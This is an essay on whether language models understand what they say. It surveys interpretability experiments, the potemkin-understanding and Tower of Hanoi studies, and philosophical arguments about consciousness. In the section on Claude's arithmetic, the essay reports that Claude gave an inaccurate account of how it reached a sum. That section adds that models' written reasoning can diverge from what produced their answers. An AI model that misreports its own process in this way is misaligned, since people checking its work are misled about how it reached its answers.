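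The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training to see how it went from memorising answers to calculating them. The circuit for adding angles had begun to form while the model was still failing on new sums. Training also penalised large weights, which discouraged memorisation, and accuracy on new sums jumped once the memorised answers were gone.

This is the clearest evidence that a network trained to predict can come to contain a general method. Someone gave LOOK-UP its table and EQUATION its formula, but this network replaced a table with something like a formula during training. This is still very little compared with understanding a topic, since the network cannot explain why the method works and can only do sums on that clock.

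### A city map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some models were trained only on the shortest routes, or slight variations on them, and another was trained on 91 million random walks through the streets. Nearly all the turns these models predicted were legal.

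The researchers argued that this was a weak test, giving the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand discs deep. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time. They therefore tested whether the taxi models treated two routes to the same corner alike, since taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same turns open to them. They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' chosen turns with the legal turn the models rated lowest.

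| Training routes | Same-place test (perfect score 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. Some streets on this map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. Random errors could not explain these flaws, because routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors produced a much more accurate map. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa said that the model was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

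Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. (Two of them had proposed the three levels of understanding, so they had a stake in the result.) For 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the network's activity, at least nine times out of ten, when the taxi was there. They could also identify which intersection the network connected with a given turn, and it was correct for 89 percent of legal turns.

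The researchers then changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's location. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the feature for its corner and added the feature for another corner, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The model chose the right turn for the new corner in 93 percent of 200 trials, compared with 8 percent when they used the features of randomly chosen corners and 0 percent when they changed nothing. They also found a representation of the destination's direction. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

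According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appeared because the model had a good map but lost track of its position on it. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's space, so their features interfere. Training rides typically began about nine turns from the destination, but rides in the test that produced the strange map typically began 32 turns away. When the taxi was late in a long ride and still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the feature for another intersection could become stronger. The model then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection but impossible at the taxi's actual location.

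To check this, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every turn. The share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 percent. Success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 percent, and the score on the same-place test only from 0.52 to 0.69. The model therefore made most of its illegal turns in ordinary rides because it lost its place, but much of its trouble with detours remained after the correction.

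The original verdict looks right for the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 and 17 percent of the intersections in these models, although both models had a working compass. Predicting only the best routes requires little knowledge of the other streets. Vafa's group found a similar result with Othello. A model trained on random games recognised when different openings led to the same position, while one trained on championship games usually did not. Whether a network acquires a good map seems to depend heavily on what its training requires it to distinguish.

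### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton explained why with a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, and the same law explains falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained one on simulated planets, and it predicted their paths accurately even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

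They then gave the model a few more examples in which the right answer was the force on the planet. They reasoned that a learner reveals its assumptions by how it generalises from a few cases, so a learner that already uses Newton's law should need very little help to work out forces. The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a nonsensical one, and a different one for different sets of data. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks instead of one law.

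*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the way the experiment presented space. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random vector, so the model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out accurate distances, which Newton's law depends on.

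Liu and colleagues made three changes. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back the model could look. With a long view of the past, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With a very short one, it came to represent forces. The reason is visible in the mathematics. Over a short time step Δt,

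next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only the last two positions has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It cannot fit an ellipse to two points, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force.

A sceptic can fairly say that the researchers removed the easier method and left Newton's as the only good one. The result shows that this kind of network can represent forces, but not that it will do so when it can predict well without them. This is a difficulty for the evidential version of the Turing-style argument, because excellent predictions of orbits had a better explanation than a grasp of gravity. But neither network was trained on text, whereas a language model's training data includes Newton's law in thousands of textbooks. A language model therefore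 doesn't have to discover the law from positions, and whether it uses the law to solve a problem is a separate question.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

The small network that added on a clock used one elegant method, but larger models appear to do ordinary arithmetic with several rougher ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the answer is around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95. The network combines these results to produce 95.

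None of these parts adds the numbers by itself, and together they can fail in ways that school addition does not. A model with only the estimate and the last digit would turn an estimate of 89 into 85, the nearest number ending in 5. But the rules are not arbitrary. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and a person who checks a bill by rounding the prices uses an estimate in much the same way.

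Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. They reported in 2025 that it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but they had found no sign of this method in the network. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned the addition itself separately, by getting sums right.

Claude's explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95 is correct, and explaining is one of the abilities on Alison Hills's list. But it is false as a report of what Claude did. This doesn't matter to an oral examiner who is asking about arithmetic, but one who asks "How did you get that?" to find out what produced the answer can be misled. The written reasoning of newer models raises a similar problem. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with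 whether the final answer is right, and that some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, tended to prefer the pair on the far right, and gave its quality as their reason. We don't conclude that they understood nothing about stockings. But a person who has just added two numbers on paper can usually say correctly which steps they took, so the comparison with people is weaker for arithmetic than for shopping.

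### Does a patchwork rule out understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare its answers to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. A reliable mechanism can therefore be overridden by others. In one experiment on logic, researchers found a circuit that distinguished valid from invalid arguments, whatever their subject. But models were less likely to accept a valid argument with the absurd premise that all vegetations are institutions, because other parts of the network reacted to the absurdity.

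People make this mistake too, and they are also more inclined to accept a bad argument if its conclusion sounds true. People also mix methods in arithmetic. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, work out 7 × 80 from it, and estimate 7 × 83 before they calculate it. Nobody says that they fail to understand multiplication because they recall one answer and work out another. By the same standard, a mixture of mechanisms does not by itself show that a model lacks understanding.

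Beckmann and Queloz think people have more control over this mixture than language models do. A person can notice that a shortcut has gone wrong, override it, and look for a single principle to replace a collection of rules. In their view, this search for simplicity is much of what justifies our trust in someone who understands a subject. They find only scattered signs of such control in language models, which is a reason to expect models' understanding to be less dependable than an expert's. But models could still understand something through their better mechanisms, just as a student who makes algebra mistakes under pressure can still understand some algebra.

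On a model-based account, it matters which mechanism produces the answers about a given subject. Researchers can sometimes separate these mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues (2025) distinguished the parts of a model used for many different inputs from those used for only a few. When they removed the parts used for only a few, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. At least some of its reasoning was therefore not recitation.

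Chen and colleagues ask how accurate and coherent an internal model must be, and whether it can be isolated from the rest of what the system represents. The network that did clock arithmetic meets a strict standard of accuracy, but only on a tiny subject. The Othello and random-walk models have largely accurate maps that they do not always use well. All three are small networks trained for a single purpose. The work on Claude was done on versions from 2024, which are far less capable than the models that now prove theorems.

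None of these experiments looked for a map of chemistry, but their methods suggest how to look for one. Researchers would first find the features that represent a molecule's shape and polarity. They would then change the model's representation of a molecule from bent to straight, keeping the question the same, and see whether the model's answers about charge, solubility and boiling point changed as a chemist would expect. If only the answer about shape changed, the model would have the separate facts but not the connections between them.

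## What do the models' strange mistakes show?

A model that had learned facts about molecules without the connections between them might reveal this through its mistakes. For example, it might explain correctly why water, a bent molecule, is polar, and then say that hydrogen sulphide, which is bent in much the same way, is not. Critics often argue from such mistakes as follows:

1. Anyone who understands a principle applies it correctly in easy cases.
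2. This model states the principle correctly but misapplies it in an easy case.
3. Therefore this model does not understand the principle.

If this argument works, it undermines much of the evidence for understanding, because a correct explanation could come from a model that understands nothing. But premise 1 is a generalisation from experience with people. The argument therefore depends on what causes the models' mistakes, and on whether people who understand a subject avoid similar ones.

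### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested the argument experimentally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the sham villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They first explain why examinations work for people. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. An examiner could ask a student to judge any number of poems, but a few are enough, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few regular ways. A student who thinks the pattern is five, eight and five will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake.

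An interpretation of a concept is any rule f that sorts all the relevant texts into correct and incorrect, and f\* is the right rule. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any person whose interpretation answers them all correctly must have the interpretation f\*. A test made of these questions is valid for people, and it is also valid for models if they can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. A model with an interpretation that no person would have might answer every keystone question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

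The study used definitions as its keystones, since we usually trust someone who can define a haiku to recognise one. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce new ones that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, but used words that did not rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it seemed to recognise that they did not rhyme.

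The table shows how often some of the models were wrong about concepts they had defined correctly. In classification, guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

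These models might have had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, like the student who counts eight syllables. To test this, the researchers had models write examples and then asked them, in a separate query, whether each example fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, did so only about 2 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent with each other but matched the researchers' much less often, which looks more like an ordinary misconception than an empty definition.

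In another procedure, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. In one question, a stranger at a family reunion says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." The children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. The stranger and the listener are great-grandchildren of the brothers, so they are third cousins. The model gave that answer, then rejected it when grading. Across all models, the grades were wrong 31 percent of the time. However, the models also graded answers into which they had tried to introduce a subtle error, so some of the wrong grades may only show that they had failed to introduce one.

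The study's main weakness is that no people took the tests. The researchers give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people who can define a slant rhyme misjudge one. Some of the tasks also have debatable answers. For the psychological biases, models had to classify Reddit posts by whether the writer showed a certain bias, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got 41 percent of these wrong, compared with 9 percent of the classifications in game theory, where the answer follows from the numbers. But debatable answers cannot explain all the mistakes. The same model failed in 63 percent of its attempts to construct a game with given properties, and a program checked those attempts.

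The definition of understanding is also too strict. It requires f to equal f\* for every relevant text, so a poet who misjudged a single rhyme would not count as understanding rhyme. Since understanding has degrees, a model that classifies 72 percent of examples correctly may partly understand the concept.

### Do newer models still do this?

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence comes from structural engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes pairs of problems, one sound and one flawed, that differ in a single number or premise. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the cases it got wrong. In five of those eight, it still gave figures for an impossible state, such as the bending moment left by a load that would have made the structure collapse.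 In 14 of 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 ran the check that reveals the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Models in 2026 can therefore still state a point and fail to act on it, although on much harder problems than rhyming. The cause may be a habit of always giving an answer, which training could encourage, rather than a failure to see what the flaw implies.

Two older failures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 researchers found that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could much less often name her son. In 2024 another team made models fail at school maths problems by adding irrelevant remarks, such as that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average. These were fair criticisms of the models of the time. But GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and it cannot have done so by relying on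 the familiar wording of school maths problems.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most public dispute about models' failures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the seven on top of it. Anyone who understands this method can in principle solve the puzzle at any size. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

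Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent without their own agent present. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places, and in Blocks World the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

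In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, which is odd for a system following a rule. The Apple researchers concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise.

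Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the tests. The models failed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but those puzzles have no solution. A full answer to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks has 32,767 moves and takes about 330,000 tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

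The objection to the impossible puzzles is right, and Shojaee and colleagues later left them out. But a limit on output cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the answer has 255 moves and needs only about 2,600 tokens. The first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a retest in which no answer was cut short, so length limits were not the main problem there. The short program is also weak evidence of understanding, since it appears in many programming textbooks.

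Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had trouble mainly with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The failure with six pairs in a boat for three was entirely due to the test, since that version has no solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

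### A collapse made of small slips

That remaining failure could still be a failure of execution. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found sharp drops in accuracy. They reasoned that accuracy should decline gradually if models follow a method, and abruptly if they match patterns.

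Their own formula casts doubt on this. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so if each move is right with probability p, the whole solution is right with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). Since each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even a player with a constant error rate per move will seem to collapse as disks are added.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors follow a different curve. On their account, a model's attention strays slightly to irrelevant tokens, and these small disturbances add up over a long text until one of them pushes the model to a wrong token. Their formula depends on the amount of noise, r, the length of the task, c, and the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When there are two such directions, it becomes

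accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

The table compares both formulas. The third column is based on an assumed error rate of one move in a hundred, and the fourth on a value of r chosen to give 63 percent at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 63% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 22% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 6% |

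Under the second formula, the model looks perfect with five disks and incapable with nine, even though its method is the same. Raju and Netrapalli gave three models an explicit rule for each move and labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed, following their curve. The formula also fitted most of their other tasks. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, possibly because that model changes its method with the length of the numbers, but it did fit once the prompt prescribed a single method.

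This is good evidence that the models lost their place while following the rule. A person who had to dictate 255 moves without seeing the disks might lose track too, and we would not conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. But we would expect them to notice eventually that something had gone wrong. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write down both its move and the resulting position, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one.

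Longer tasks remain harder for current models. *PetriBench* (September 2026), a test of reasoning about changing systems, reports that several leading models reliably solve easy tasks, but accuracy falls as difficulty rises. Mistakes matter less when something catches them, as the proof checker Lean does when a model writes a proof of several thousand lines.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky called these competence and performance. A student can do well on a test without competence by cheating, or do badly despite having it by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers consider both possibilities when they judge people, but that with models they readily suspect success without competence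 and seldom suspect failure despite it.

Millière and Rathkopf call one form of this bias auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test. In one of their examples, researchers tested whether models can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Some models did badly when asked which sentence was better English, but often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question also required the models to report a judgment about grammar, which is a further skill.

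Comparing models with people under unequal conditions can also mislead. In a study of sentences with several nested clauses, people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

A defender of models could abuse this idea by blaming every failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of the grammar example suggests that an extra demand excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is independent of the ability being tested. Answer length does not meet the first condition in the Tower of Hanoi case, because shorter answers did not fix the problem. The second condition can be hard to apply. Models that solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Their defenders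 replied that the new version requires counting positions, which the models did badly. The two sides disagree partly about whether counting is separate from reasoning by analogy.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a successful method because people use a different one. A model can add even if its method is unfamiliar, as long as the method is general. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mentions a related habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability, so it is important to check how people actually perform.

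### How people go wrong

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from potemkin understanding in that these people could not give the explanation, whereas the models could give it but not use it.

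Physics students are a closer match. Around 1990 the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur gave his students a test about force, worded in everyday language, and many who could solve standard examination problems did badly. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things". Many students could state Newton's laws and still believe that a ball thrown upwards carries a force from the hand that gradually runs out. According to Newton, the only forces on the ball once it has left the hand are gravity and air resistance.

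Examinations designed for people are therefore not always valid even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues could answer that the physics examinations lacked the right keystone. Because so many students make the same mistake about the ball, teachers can add a question that catches it. Nobody has studied models' misunderstandings long enough to write such questions for models, and tests of human misconceptions may miss the mistakes models make. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), which covers the physics of medical scanners, Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten questions about misconceptions right and GPT-5.4 got nine. The sample is tiny, and good results on such questions would show only that the models avoid the mistakes people make.

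Students' mistakes may also be less regular than the haiku example suggests. The psychologist Michael McCloskey thought that students have a mistaken but fairly consistent theory of motion. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, argued that students have many loose fragments of knowledge and use different ones in different situations. If diSessa is right, people can be incoherent about a concept too.

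People even answer impossible questions. Around 1980, French researchers told young schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an answer from the numbers. They presumably knew that the number of animals has nothing to do with the captain's age, but they had learned that a sum at school always has an answer.

### A difference in kind or in pattern?

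*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) treats the models' errors as different in kind from human errors. It describes models that correctly explain how to compare two decimals and then compare them wrongly. It attributes this to separate, uncoordinated pathways for explaining and doing, a condition it calls "computational split-brain syndrome". Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this description. But people also learn to explain things and to do them separately, which is why a retired tennis coach may explain a serve better than most players can and still be unable to hit one.

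Taken one at a time, most of the models' errors have a human counterpart. They differ from human errors mainly in the abilities they occur alongside. Schoolchildren calculate the captain's age, but a qualified engineer who had just written that a structure would collapse would hardly go on to report the forces in it.

Mancoridis and colleagues need to show only that models' mistakes follow a different pattern from people's, because an examination tests a few abilities and assumes that the rest come with them. But the same difference weakens the argument that models' failures show a lack of understanding, because that argument also assumes human patterns. In an invented example, people who understand a principle fail an easy question about it 2 percent of the time, and people who do not understand it fail half the time. One failure then divides the odds that a person understands by 25. If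 a model that understood the principle would fail 20 percent of the time, because its abilities are more uneven, and a model that did not would still fail half the time, the same failure divides the odds by only 2.5. Critics who say that human examinations are invalid for models therefore cannot also interpret a model's mistakes as if a person had made them.

### When a failure counts against understanding

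Suppose a model explains polarity correctly and then says that hydrogen sulphide is not polar. An examiner should ask again several times, in new conversations and different words, and let the model reason before it answers. If the model is now right nearly every time, the mistake was a slip or came from how the question was asked. Such a mistake is no evidence that the model fails to understand polarity, though it is still a reason not to trust a single answer.

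If the mistake persists, the examiner should try other molecules. The model may be right about small ones, including some that are new to it, and go wrong only when it has to keep track of dozens of atoms. In that case, it understands polarity within limits. The Tower of Hanoi results are similar, since the models could follow the rule for a hundred moves but not for a thousand. Anyone who claims that the models understood the puzzle should state that limit, just as we say that a student understands mechanics but not yet rotation.

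A failure shows that a model lacks understanding when it also gives us reason to discount the model's successes. If a model were right about the molecules in textbooks but did no better than chance on all others, however the examiner put the question, memory would account for its right answers, and its explanation of polarity would be recitation. The potemkin results do not show so complete a failure. Models that had learned only definitions should have misclassified about half the examples. The models tested misclassified 28 percent, although superficial clues in the examples may have helped them.

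## Does understanding require consciousness, purposes or beliefs?

Even if a model answered every question about polarity correctly, some philosophers would deny that it understood polarity. They think that understanding requires consciousness, purposes or beliefs, and that a skilled system may have none of them.

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, use an imaginary chatbot called Z to ask whether understanding requires consciousness. Z's code and weights are public, it performs only mathematical operations on its input, and it excels at every language test anyone can think of, apparently without experiencing anything. It is the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. People who say that Z understands use a functional definition, on which understanding a task means performing it at least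 as well as a human expert. People who deny that Z understands also require conscious experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky do not choose between these definitions, but they think much of the disagreement about language models comes from people using different ones.

One might object that Z is impossible because nothing could perform so well without consciousness. If so, good performance is evidence of consciousness, and a critic cannot dismiss a very capable model by saying it isn't conscious. If consciousness makes no difference to performance, we cannot tell by examining a model whether it is conscious, and the critic needs a separate argument that understanding requires consciousness. John Searle and David Bourget have each offered one.

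### Could a state that is never conscious be about anything?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claimed that every unconscious state with original intentionality is "at least potentially conscious". A thought has original intentionality because it is about something in its own right, unlike a road sign, which is about a bend in the road only because people use it that way.

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument, which starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but someone can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing it of the morning star. Searle called this way of thinking of a thing an aspect. In simplified form, his argument is:

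1. Every genuine thought is about its object under some aspect.
2. An unconscious brain state is only a pattern of activity in neurons, and neurons have no aspects.
3. Such a state can therefore get an aspect only from the conscious thought it could become.
4. So a state that could never become conscious is not a genuine thought.

If Searle is right and language models cannot be conscious, their internal states are about molecules only in the way that a road sign is about a bend. If the models can be conscious, his argument doesn't count against them.

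The second premise is the weakest. Neurons also have relations to things outside the head, and many philosophers hope to explain aspects by these relations. Kriegel points out that Searle does not explain how a conscious thought gets its aspect either. If the aspect comes from some natural relation between the brain and Venus, an unconscious state could presumably have the same relation. If it comes from something beyond nature, few scientists will accept the argument, and Searle himself regarded consciousness as a biological process. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original intentionality from the fake kind. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether states that can never become conscious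 count as "mental".

A model's answers about Venus can also depend on which name the question uses. The model gives "after sunset" as the time to look for the evening star and "before dawn" for the morning star. Researchers could check whether it has a separate feature for each name, and whether changing one feature alters only the matching answers. Searle would say that we are only describing the model as if it had thoughts. But a positive result would at least identify something other than consciousness that distinguishes one aspect from the other, and Searle thought nothing else could.

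### Seeing how big the Sun is

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, concludes that to grasp a proposition is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. Most accounts treat grasping as the core of understanding. In one of Bourget's examples, twelve-year-old Tara reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it and can work out that the Sun must be about 109 times as wide, but she appreciates how big the Sun is only when she finds a scale drawing of the two. She has learned no new fact from the drawing and gained little new ability to reason about the Sun, but her experience has changed.

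The main rival theory is that grasping is an ability to draw conclusions, which is close to what Stephen Grimm and Alison Hills say about understanding. Bourget objects that any proposition has infinitely many consequences, while a brain can draw only finitely many. So if we measured grasp by the share of consequences a person can draw, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. He adds that a person who sees no colours could learn to draw more conclusions about colours than most sighted people and still not grasp what red is like.

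The objection about infinity defeats only a crude measure of understanding, the share of all consequences a person can draw. A chemistry examiner checks whether a student can answer the questions that matter in chemistry. The examples of colour and of Tara are stronger, but both concern things that people can see. Bourget's treatment of arithmetic is less favourable to his theory. He notes that 7 × 100 = 700 is obvious, while the same fact in binary notation, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. He infers that with large numbers we mostly grasp the written symbols and the rules for using them, and hardly grasp the numbers. But an accountant who cannot picture a billion can still understand how a debt of a billion grows at 5 percent interest. Much of what we ordinarily call understanding therefore seems to need little grasping in Bourget's sense.

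Science raises the same problem. Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, says that grasp can be partial, depending on how much of a thought's content a person experiences or is ready to experience. He also thinks that human experience doesn't extend to viruses, electrons or galaxies. But chemists explain the polarity of ammonia by where its electrons are. On this theory, chemists can grasp only part of the explanation, perhaps the lopsided shape, although they understand polarity as well as anyone does. Either a little experience is enough for excellent understanding, or their understanding depends mostly on thoughts that nobody experiences, which a model might have too.

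Bourget discusses a philosophy student who can state a complicated claim but sees why it must be true only after years of training. She works it out in inner speech. Bourget grants that we can imagine the same reasoning happening unconsciously, but says he wants to know how people actually do it. That is reasonable for a theory of human understanding, but the question about language models is whether a different kind of system could do it another way, and his argument does not rule that out.

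### The feeling of understanding

The feeling of understanding often misleads us, which is an obvious objection to any theory that links understanding to experience. Chen and colleagues call the feeling an unreliable guide. In a well-known puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let you switch. Most people feel they can see that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. But the first choice is right only one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. Someone who works this out by listing the cases may understand it without any feeling of insight.

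In Bourget's theory, grasping a proposition means experiencing it, and the "aha!" feeling is a separate experience that may or may not accompany it. Bourget can therefore answer the puzzle, but he also suggests that many of the experiences involved in thinking go unnoticed. If so, neither the student nor the examiner can tell from the student's reported experience whether the student has grasped a proof. They have to rely on the student's answers, as they would with a machine.

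### Meaning without experience

In the 2026 preprint *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that a system can understand without experiencing anything. They distinguish the structure of meaning, which consists of relations among concepts, from a person's conscious access to it. Their main example is the mathematical idea of a group. The rotations of a square form a group, for instance, because doing one after another always gives another rotation, and each can be undone. Évariste Galois introduced the idea in the nineteenth century, and it had consequences that neither he nor anyone else had thought of. They conclude that meaning can exist without anyone experiencing it.

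This is plausible, but a textbook on group theory contains much of the same structure and understands nothing. The defence therefore depends on their further claim that a system understands when it is sensitive to the structure, so that it can connect concepts in new ways that make sense. A textbook cannot do that. They also discuss Mary, the scientist who knows everything about colour but has never seen any. In their view, seeing red gives her a new kind of access to something she already understood, and adds nothing to its meaning. (They also use the mathematics of quantum theory to model how concepts combine, but the argument about consciousness doesn't depend on it.)

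### Grief and algebra

Their reply about Mary is much more convincing for some subjects than for others. In algebra, (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², because multiplying out the brackets gives +ab and −ab, which cancel. Someone who understands this can see at once that 19 × 21 is 400 − 1, or 399, and that 18 × 22 is 400 − 4, or 396. One person may picture a large square with a small one cut out of it, and another may only work through the symbols, but we say that both understand the equation. It is hard to name anything about it that a system with no experiences would have to miss.

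With grief, though, Chen and colleagues find it plausible that understanding the person requires putting ourselves in their place, and that this requires experiencing what grief is like. A model that has read thousands of accounts may know that the first birthday after a death is often hard, and why, but if it has never felt anything, it doesn't know what the loss feels like.

| Subject | What a system without experience could grasp | What it would lack |
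|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Why the middle terms cancel | Nothing obvious |
| Chemistry | Why ammonia is polar | What ammonia smells like |
| Criminal law | How intention affects guilt | What a prison sentence is like |
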